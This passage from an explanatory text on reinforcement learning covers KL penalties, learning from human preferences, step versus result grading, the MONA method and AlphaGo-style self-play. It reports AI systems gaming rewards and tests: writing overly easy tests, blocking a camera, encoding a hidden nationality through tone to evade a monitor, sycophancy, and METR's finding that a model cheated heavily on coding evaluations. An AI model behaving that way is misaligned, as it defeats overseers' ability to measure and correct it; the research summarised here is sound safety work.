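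Reinforcement learning with a badly estimated penalty therefore produced an agent much worse than the policy it was supposed to improve on. Setting a minimum width didn't solve the problem. Rudner and colleagues argue that the penalty has to weaken away from the demonstrations, so that the agent copies the expert in familiar states and explores in unfamiliar ones.

### Loosening the penalty for language models

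RLVR has no reward model to exploit, which removes one of the main reasons for the penalty, so some developers have dropped the penalty. *EXPO* (2026) describes the algorithm DAPO as giving up the stability the penalty provides in exchange for unconstrained exploration. EXPO adjusts the strength of the penalty according to how many problems the model currently gets right. Other researchers reduce the penalty on a fixed schedule. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) replaces reverse KL with forward KL, arguing that reverse KL confines the model to reasoning the reference policy already covers and so limits its performance.

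Strictly, reverse KL imposes that ceiling only on answers with a reference probability of zero. In the maze, a small enough β removes the ceiling for a path with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Loosening the penalty does not remove the separate obstacle of sampling.

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, tested several of these options on a 7-billion-parameter model, using three sets of competition-style mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.7 per cent of problems at the first attempt, averaged over the three sets. GRPO with the usual penalty raised this to 26.6 per cent, and GRPO without it to 25.8 per cent. Forward KL reached 26.5 per cent, and beat GRPO with the usual penalty only when the model had 256 attempts at each problem.

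Removing the penalty led to much higher rewards in training, which Lee, Kang and Hwang interpret as overfitting to the reward. But the accuracy gap of 0.8 percentage points is small compared with the variation between repeated tests, and the model without the penalty scored slightly higher on one of the three sets. So the experiment is little evidence that removing the penalty does harm, but it shows no benefit either.

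Their own method, SAGE, keeps the penalty but changes the reference policy. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a *guide function* q, so the optimal policy becomes proportional to q × π_ref × e^(reward/β). If q were 100 for the path to the better exit in the maze and 1 for every other path, the optimal policy at β = 1 would take that path in 5.2 per cent of runs instead of 0.05 per cent.

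Nobody knows in advance which answers should have a high q. The most successful version of SAGE raises it where the model gives many possible next tokens a similar probability, because a solution could often take a different course there. This version solved 28.4 per cent of problems at the first attempt. On one set of problems, 3.3 per cent of correct solutions used proof by contradiction after training with SAGE, compared with 0.8 per cent after ordinary GRPO. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword search. The starting model already used the technique occasionally, and SAGE still cannot reach an answer with a reference probability of zero.

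### The penalty as a safeguard

At β = 1, the optimal policy in the maze takes the path to the better exit only about once in 1,800 runs. If that path goes through someone's garden, the penalty is useful because it keeps the agent away.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why it is attractive to penalise an agent for departing from human-like behaviour. A reward rarely includes everything people care about, so a policy that earns an extremely high reward may do so in a harmful way. If trusted people would never behave like that, keeping the agent close to their behaviour can prevent the harm even if nobody foresaw it. However, the agent also gives up some harmless policies that would have been better.

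KL divergence suits this purpose better than some other measures. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. If the designer instead limited this distance to 0.1, the agent could walk through the garden in 10 per cent of runs even if the reference policy never did. With KL divergence, the penalty for doing so would be infinite.

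Cohen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the penalty gives unreliable protection when the reference policy only predicts what trusted people would do. Suppose a person would never disable an alarm, but a model of that person assigns this action a probability of 0.1 per cent because it has no data on the person in a similar situation. An agent that disables the alarm with the same probability has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

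A capable agent could exploit this uncertainty. For example, suppose a model that predicts a teacher's side of a conversation assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to the teacher staying silent from now on. If the agent says nothing for the next hundred turns, its total penalty is at most 6.9 nats. Each silence raises the predicted probability that the next turn will be silent too, so the penalty per turn is almost zero after the first few turns.

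Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised predictor that covers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Once something simple and unprecedented has happened, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while diverging only slightly from the predictor. The bound on this divergence depends on how briefly one can describe the goal, the unprecedented event and a number used in the calculation, but not on how safely the people in the data behaved. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

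They also ran an experiment in which a language model, Mixtral, played a student and an agent played the teacher. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were, and it had a fixed budget of KL divergence from Mixtral for each conversation. They used a budget because, with every value of β they tried, the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or never started learning.

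With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget to become more silent and partly succeeded. Ten nats are enough for an agent to always do something that Mixtral would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student. When another language model compared the conversations, it rated Mixtral's own teaching above the 10-nat agent's in about 85 per cent of pairs and above the 20-nat agent's in about 89 per cent.

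The experiment supports part of the argument, since the agent found a simple, non-human behaviour that incurred only a small penalty under the predictor. That behaviour was silence, which is not catastrophic, and the researchers acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the failure their theorem describes.

The penalty for a change can also be small because the change affects only a few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses a form of RLVR without known solutions, in which an attempt earns a reward if its final answer agrees with the majority of the model's own attempts. The model can earn that reward by always giving the same final answer, whatever its reasoning. The penalty is summed over all tokens, and the final answer contains only a few, so the penalty for this collapse is much smaller than if the reasoning changed as well. The argument is mathematical, but it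 shows why a small total divergence does not guarantee a small change in the important parts of the output.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the demonstrator. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 1 and 0. The cautious policy gives them 0.7 and 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 30 per cent of the time. If one of the plausible models is correct, an agent that stays within a given divergence of this policy is also within that divergence of the real demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large models.

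Cohen and colleagues want the agent to stop and ask for help when the reference policy is uncertain, which conflicts with Rudner and colleagues' proposal to leave it free to explore in that case. Asking is safer when a mistake could be disastrous, but in the maze, an agent that asked for help would get the adviser's usual directions to the exit worth 6.

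## Human approval as the reward

A reference policy can only reflect behaviour that someone has recorded. People can also guide an agent beyond those recordings by watching its attempts and choosing the ones they like, so that their approval becomes the reward.

Judging an attempt at a task takes less skill than demonstrating it. Most people can't do a backflip, but they can tell a clean landing from a fall. The difference is even greater when the agent has an unfamiliar body. For example, Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and nobody has practice moving its joints.

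### Backflips from 900 choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught Hopper to do backflips without a demonstration or a hand-written reward. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted, and reinforcement learning adjusted its policy to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicted.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called it a tie or declined to compare them.
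3. The reward model trained on all the choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so they knew what they wanted to see.

Contractors also compared clips of the agent's behavior on tasks with a known reward, which was hidden from the agent. In simulated robotics, an agent trained on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched one trained on the true reward. The results in Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on people's choices beat one trained on the game's own score with the same type of algorithm. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the contractors tended to prefer clips that showed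 any progress towards overtaking.

In Q\*bert, the agent trained on people's choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Breakout, the agent did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning even when the choices came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Each result with human judges comes from a single run.

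People also had to keep judging throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. One agent in Pong, a simple version of table tennis, learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies.

### Adding demonstrations

A judge can only choose between things the agent has done. An agent that acts at random mostly produces clips that look alike, so the reward model learns very little from the judge's choices.

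Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore had the agent imitate an expert game tester first. The agent then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them made by a program that knew the true score. Some versions added automatic comparisons that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. These are average scores in five of the nine games, with automatic comparisons included in the last column:

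| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |

Demonstrations helped a lot in games where the agent would otherwise rarely reach a reward. They hurt in Enduro, where the agent could outscore the expert without them. In Breakout, a strong player opens a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The expert never did this, and Ibarz and colleagues think the automatic comparisons hurt because they favoured the expert's style of play. Breakout scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered tunnelling, so the difference between 100 and 85 is weak evidence by itself.

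Human judges did about as well as the program in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the person cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then gain reward by letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise deaths, and the agent became passive. The person also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that made no progress, an effect that Ibarz and colleagues call a "reward pit".

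Judges who reward progress can help or hinder exploration. Progress towards overtaking is close to what the score measures in Enduro, but in the other games the judge's idea of progress was a poor substitute for the score.

Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents on finished reward models that no longer received comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. This gap didn't persist when comparisons continued during training, because a judge could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared. However, the judge has to notice the exploit in a clip lasting less than two seconds.

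### When good work looks wrong

Even an expert can misjudge a move. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled top players and looked like a blunder. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that people recognised it as brilliant only after the game. If the players' first impressions had been the reward, training would have made the move less likely.

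People can also approve of bad work because it fits what they already think. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of *sycophancy*, in which a chatbot trained on ratings agrees with its users' beliefs instead of telling them the truth.

Even a slight preference for the familiar among raters can have a large effect on what a model says. Suppose a model knows two equally funny jokes and tells the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. Raters choose the first in 55 per cent of comparisons, only because it sounds more like other jokes they know. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first joke's reward is then about 0.2 higher than the second's. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the first joke's odds by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, and tells it 92 per cent of the time. If the raters had been indifferent, the proportions would have stayed at 60 and 40.

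Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call raters' preference for typical answers *typicality bias*. They found it in datasets of human preferences and argue that it plays a central part in *mode collapse*, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers. Mode collapse had usually been attributed to a fault in the training algorithms. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that raters favour answers to which an untuned model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, and that collecting more preferences does not remove the effect. A reward model that perfectly predicted raters' preferences would therefore reproduce the bias.

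Familiarity is a reasonable clue to quality when raters have little else to go on. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective, and cites an experiment in which raising the temperature added more incoherence than novelty. But familiarity misleads raters when an unusual answer is just as good or better.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve this. Language models that grade text also tend to prefer text they find easy to predict, no matter who wrote it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tracks this tendency across the stages of a model's training and finds that training after the first, general stage makes the model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes its preferences as a judge.

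### How much variety is lost

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). RLHF performed better than supervised fine-tuning on inputs unlike the training data, but its answers were less varied. A user who wants one reliable answer may accept this tradeoff. The lack of variety is more of a drawback if the model will go on to learn by trial and error, because a model that makes eight nearly identical attempts at a problem has explored only one approach.

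Later studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reduced it. After DPO, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. These figures overstate the problem, since many factual questions have only one right answer.

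*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, however, reports that some families of models lose the most variety during supervised fine-tuning. It also finds that collapse is not inevitable, and that some models are more varied than the data they are supposed to match. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* mentions that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data, so human preferences were apparently not the source of that tendency.

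A model can also describe a varied distribution but fail to sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested requests for which every option should be equally likely. Models trained to follow instructions gave the same option more than 94 per cent of the time. For some requests, the most likely option led by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one, which no temperature setting available to users could overcome. This work links the problem to instruction training in general, not just to preference training.

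*Verbalized Sampling* is named after a method that uses this gap between describing and choosing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The method needs no further training, so at least some of the missing variety must still be in the model.

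Another approach changes the training itself. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to the usual reward. On a general test of conversation, its three models gave more varied answers than models trained with ordinary RLHF, and GPT-4 scored the answers higher. Because GPT-4 is a language model, its scores are weak evidence of whether people would like the unusual answers.

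*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the broadest claim about lost variety, arguing that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests and that this could harm human creativity in the long term. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of its main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. The best-known result was that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters, but four different ways of analysing the answers contradicted this.

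Their second objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor about time resembles a recipe, however original they are. With a stricter baseline, some of the similarity remained, but much of it came from answering the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompting reliably increased variety, although *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that the remedy must come from training. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. Even if it is, similarity between models would not show that human preferences caused it, because developers also train their models on much of the same text.

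### Grading each step or only the result

A person who misjudges unfamiliar methods may still recognise a good result. Someone who compares finished runs through the maze, and can see what each exit is worth, will prefer the exit worth 10 even if they would never have found it themselves. If they instead grade each turn as the agent takes it, they will give five bad marks in a row on the path to that exit.

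*Outcome supervision* grades only the result, while *process supervision* grades each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats preferences between complete attempts as an extension of outcome supervision, so the usual preference training of chatbots counts as outcome supervision. Grading each step can show where an attempt went wrong, even if it later recovered and reached the right answer. Grading only the result takes little effort if a program can do it, but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, it doesn't reveal which step caused success or failure.

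Two examples from mathematics show how each kind of grader can be wrong. A pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is the right answer reached by an invalid method. A result grader accepts this solution. In the sixteenth century, mathematicians had a formula for equations such as x³ = 15x + 4. For this equation, the formula uses the square root of −121 but still gives 4, which is correct, since 4³ = 64 = 15 × 4 + 4. A result grader accepts this solution too, but a step grader who believes that negative numbers have no square roots rejects it along with the pupil's.

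In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared grading results with grading the steps that led to them. Grading results was an efficient way to get correct final answers, but getting sound reasoning as well required grading the steps or approximating that grading. Their rule of thumb is to grade results when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and the process otherwise.

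In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues went further by having people grade each step of many machine-written solutions to mathematics problems and training a reward model to predict the grades. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains that a reward model trained only on final answers also learns to approve flawed solutions that reached the right answer by luck. Step grading improved performance by roughly 8 per cent but required considerable human labour.

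For a closer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used a large step-grading model in place of the human graders and trained smaller reward models that differed only in the kind of supervision. Each model picked one solution from 500 attempts at each problem. Step grading gave better results with every amount of training data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* acknowledges that the mathematics problems in this test may exaggerate how often a wrong method gives the right answer.

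This experiment tested how well a reward model picks out a good solution from existing attempts. It didn't test how step grading changes a model's attempts when the grades are its reward. A grader that gives low scores to unfamiliar steps does limited harm when it chooses among 500 finished solutions, but in training it would make such steps rarer with every update.

By 2026, people no longer had to grade most steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two methods that grade steps automatically. Math-Shepherd has a model continue from a given step many times and scores the step by the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, so six correct out of eight would score 0.75. PRIME derives its step rewards from the grades for final results and keeps updating them with new attempts from the model being trained.

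Automatic step grades of this kind depend on whether the model can make use of a step, not on whether the step looks familiar to anyone. Suppose an agent in the maze takes the first unrecommended turning towards the better exit, and a copy that obeys the adviser 80 per cent of the time continues from there. The copy finds that exit once in 10,000 tries, so the average return is 6.0004, compared with 6 after the recommended turning. A few hundred continuations would almost certainly not reveal the difference. Because the grades come from results, a step that sets up an exploit also scores well.

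### MONA: approval without results

All the methods described so far reinforce the steps that led to a good result. An agent can therefore learn plans that nobody taught it, including plans that nobody would want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the high return requires at least two actions, none of which would have been enough alone, such as interfering with a measurement and later benefiting from the interference.

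Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks even if nobody can detect them. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer, either a person or a model of one, forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. The agent's reward for the action is this forecast plus any immediate reward from the task.
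4. Training raises or lowers the probability of the action according to that reward alone. Later rewards have no effect on it.

MONA sets γ to 0 in the formula for the return and replaces the later rewards with the overseer's forecast. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer beforehand. MONA is meant to change the best policy, whereas potential-based reward shaping was meant to leave it unchanged.

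In the maze, suppose the overseer expects 6 from every recommended turning and 5 from any other. An agent trained with MONA learns to take the recommended turning at the first four junctions. If it once happens to reach the exit worth 10, the reward reinforces only the last turning, and the four before it are still rated below the recommended ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit all five. MONA would also leave those four turnings unreinforced if the path ran through somebody's garden, and in that case the designer wants this result.

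Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings. They gave both methods identical rewards and changed only whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but overly easy tests, so its measured return was high but its code did badly on better tests it had never seen. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured return but wrote better code. Both models tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had first prompted the model to program badly, which they believe affected what it explored.

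The second setting involved loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. In the invented data, the right decision matched nationality in every case but cash flow in only 70 per cent. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, the model's decisions changed too. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the same change did not affect its decisions.

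However, the monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still concealed it. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before their training began.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view and collect the reward twice, but an agent trained with MONA did not. When the overseer's forecasts were made less accurate, the agent sometimes failed at the task unless it could look several steps ahead. Even with very noisy forecasts, the researchers could choose a planning distance that gave good performance without the exploit.

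The results depend heavily on how the overseer makes the forecast. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with the actual result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The exploit returned because the first model learned to influence the copy. They describe a range of designs, from cautious to permissive. In the most cautious, the overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer finish the task alone. In the middle of the range, the overseer predicts how useful an action is to the agent. This allows more actions, since people can often see the merit of a plan they couldn't have devised. In the most permissive, the overseer bases the reward on the observed outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

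An agent trained with MONA misses good plans that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way because its benefit surprised everyone. They still expect MONA to allow better-than-human performance, and to a greater extent than imitation does. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks such as sycophancy, and the agent still has a reason to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because monitoring and correcting exploits seemed sufficient, and proposed it for later systems whose plans people might not understand.

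### A discovery or an exploit

Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Understanding matters because an expert's first reaction to a strange move can be mistaken. AlphaGo's Move 37 looked wrong at first, but it was a real discovery, because winning is all that counts in Go and the rules define winning exactly. In most other tasks, the reward only approximates the goal, so a high reward isn't enough to tell a discovery from reward hacking.

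One way to find out is to measure success in a way that the training didn't reward. Crossing out the threes in 13/32 gives 1/2, which is wrong, while the old formula for cubic equations still gives right answers. The unseen tests served this purpose in the programming experiment, as did the altered applications in the loan experiment. In each case, someone had to think of the second measurement, and it couldn't expose exploits that also affected it.

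The problem affects the evaluation of current systems in practice. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. METR reports a *time horizon*, which is the time people need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

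The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

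An automatic check of the final result would have accepted many of these attempts. METR could reject them because its rules covered how the model reached the result, and because the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious. METR adds that the rate of cheating may depend on the prompts and the wording of the instructions as well as on the model.

METR was somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour. It credits this partly to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since a model that loses reward for visible bad intentions may learn to hide them. That risk is a serious problem for step grading when the steps are the model's own account of what it is doing. METR also warns that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and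 OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

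## Learning games with and without human examples

Games are useful for testing what an agent gains or loses by starting from human examples, because the rules of a board game determine who won. The closest comparison comes from Go.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its *policy network* first learned to imitate human experts by predicting their moves, then improved by reinforcement learning in games against itself. A *value network* learned to predict the winner from a given position. During a game, a search program used both networks to look ahead.

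AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

That score is weaker evidence against human examples than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, a newer type of network raised playing strength by over 600 points on the Elo scale, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 per cent of games, and one with a 1,200-point lead about 99.9 per cent.

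For a fairer test, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games from an online Go server. They checked both networks on professional games:

| Measure | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Better at first | Better within 24 hours |

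A network that rated every game as even would have an error of 0.25. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network predicted winners better, but their table of errors shows the opposite. Either way, the network trained without human games agreed with professionals less often and played better Go, which suggests it learned a different style of play.

This experiment compares imitation alone with self-play alone, so it doesn't settle whether human games are a bad place to start. The closest test is a match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design, learning algorithm and search but began its training with human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won the match 89 games to 11. In a separate tournament, it was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858.

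Master also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board and on quick simulated games, so starting from human examples may not be the whole reason it lost. That start also didn't keep Master near human level, since it had already beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

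### A better target at every move

AlphaGo Zero learned quickly partly because it did not have to wait for the result of a game to find out which moves to prefer. Before each move, it searched ahead:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows a line of imagined moves. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. U is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried.
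2. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there. That estimate updates Q for every move along the line.
3. The search repeats this 1,600 times, then chooses a move according to how often it tried each one.
4. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the shares of tries in the search, and its value estimates towards the actual winner of the game.

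The bonus is

U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the probability the network gives the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant.

Suppose there are two moves, c is 1, and the network gives the familiar move a probability of 0.9 and the unfamiliar one 0.1. The familiar move has a value of 0.2 and the unfamiliar one 0.6, but the search has not yet estimated the second value. It tries the familiar move about 17 times before the unfamiliar move's bonus is large enough for that move to be chosen. Of the first 1,600 tries, about 94 per cent go to the unfamiliar move. Training then raises that move's probability from 0.1 towards 0.94, although the program has not yet won a game with it.

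If the network had given the unfamiliar move a probability of 0.001, the search would have needed about 42,000 tries to test it once. An overconfident network can therefore hide a good move, much as overspecific advice hid the better exit in the maze. To reduce this risk, AlphaGo Zero replaced a quarter of each probability with random noise at the start of every search during training. If the unfamiliar move received a tenth of the noise, the search would test it after about 125 tries.

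The search greatly increased playing strength. Without it, the large AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program.

Language models usually learn from much less informative targets. In RLVR, a model may write 100,000 tokens and then receive a single reward for the whole attempt, with no indication of which tokens mattered. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* contrasts this with AlphaGo, describing its search as suggesting a strictly better action at every move. Silver and colleagues claim only that the search *usually* selects much stronger moves than the network alone.

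### Move 37 had a human starting point

The older AlphaGo, which played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, had begun by imitating human players. DeepMind estimated that a human player would have chosen the move about once in 10,000 times, so it counts as a novel strategy. But the move is not evidence that an agent has to avoid human examples to find novel strategies.

AlphaGo could depart from human play because its later training rewarded winning and its search examined what would follow each move. One move in one match cannot show whether it would have found Move 37 sooner without the human games. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences are better evidence of what a program can discover through self-play alone.

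### StarCraft

StarCraft II is a much harder game to learn from scratch. Two players gather resources, build bases and direct armies in real time. A game can take thousands of actions, each chosen from a vast number of options. The players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they must guess what the opponent is preparing.

A beginner also learns far less from its first games in StarCraft than in Go. When two players making random moves finish a game of Go, one of them has won, so there is already a result to learn from. Two StarCraft players who issue random orders will hardly ever build an army, let alone destroy the enemy's base.

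DeepMind used human games at several stages in training AlphaStar, as Vinyals and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The program first imitated recorded games, which alone made it better than about 84 per cent of ranked players. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitating policy and extra reward for following a human player's build order. The final version ranked above 99.8 per cent of players.

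Vinyals and colleagues also ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each one contributes. The agent was far weaker without any human data. They ran this test on a reduced scale, so it doesn't prove that self-play alone would fail with much more computation. But the result fits the Minecraft one, where an agent that started from random play earned almost no reward.

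AlphaStar also needed opponents other than its latest version. Strategies in StarCraft can beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so an agent may forget how to beat an old strategy while it learns to beat a new one. The researchers therefore trained AlphaStar in a league with its past versions and with agents trained only to find its weaknesses.

### When an agent can do without human examples

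Four features of Go made human games unnecessary for AlphaGo Zero.

The game-playing program had an exact simulator because the rules determine the position after every move. Its search could therefore look ahead without mispredicting the result of any move. A robot has no exact simulator of the physical world, so it may mispredict what will happen when it picks up a glass.

AlphaGo Zero also had an indisputable reward, although people had to do some work to provide it. Human players end a game of Go by agreeing on which stones are lost, and keep playing if they disagree. A program can't settle the score this way, so AlphaGo Zero trained with an unambiguous version of the scoring rules.

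AlphaGo Zero always played against the current best version of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. A new version of the network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it. By contrast, a beginner who only ever played a champion would lose every game and learn little from the results.

Finally, each of its *trials took little time and money*. Someone playing hour-long games of Go without stopping would need about 560 years to play 4.9 million of them. The computing has become much cheaper since 2017. Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, puts the cost of training a strong Go program at a few thousand dollars, down from millions.

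StarCraft also has a simulator and a clear winner, but random play almost never reaches anything worth learning from. Learning from human games got AlphaStar past that stage. A chatbot's task of comforting a grieving user has none of the four features, because nobody can simulate the user exactly or write a program that checks whether the comfort was good.

### Self-play gets stuck on Nim

Nim has all four features and is far simpler than Go. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a program in the style of AlphaGo Zero to play it. The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026).

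Nim can be solved completely by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The first and last columns are odd, and removing the heap of 9 makes them even.

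The program learned this opening move, but its ability to judge positions fell apart as Zhou and Riis added heaps:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Winner predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
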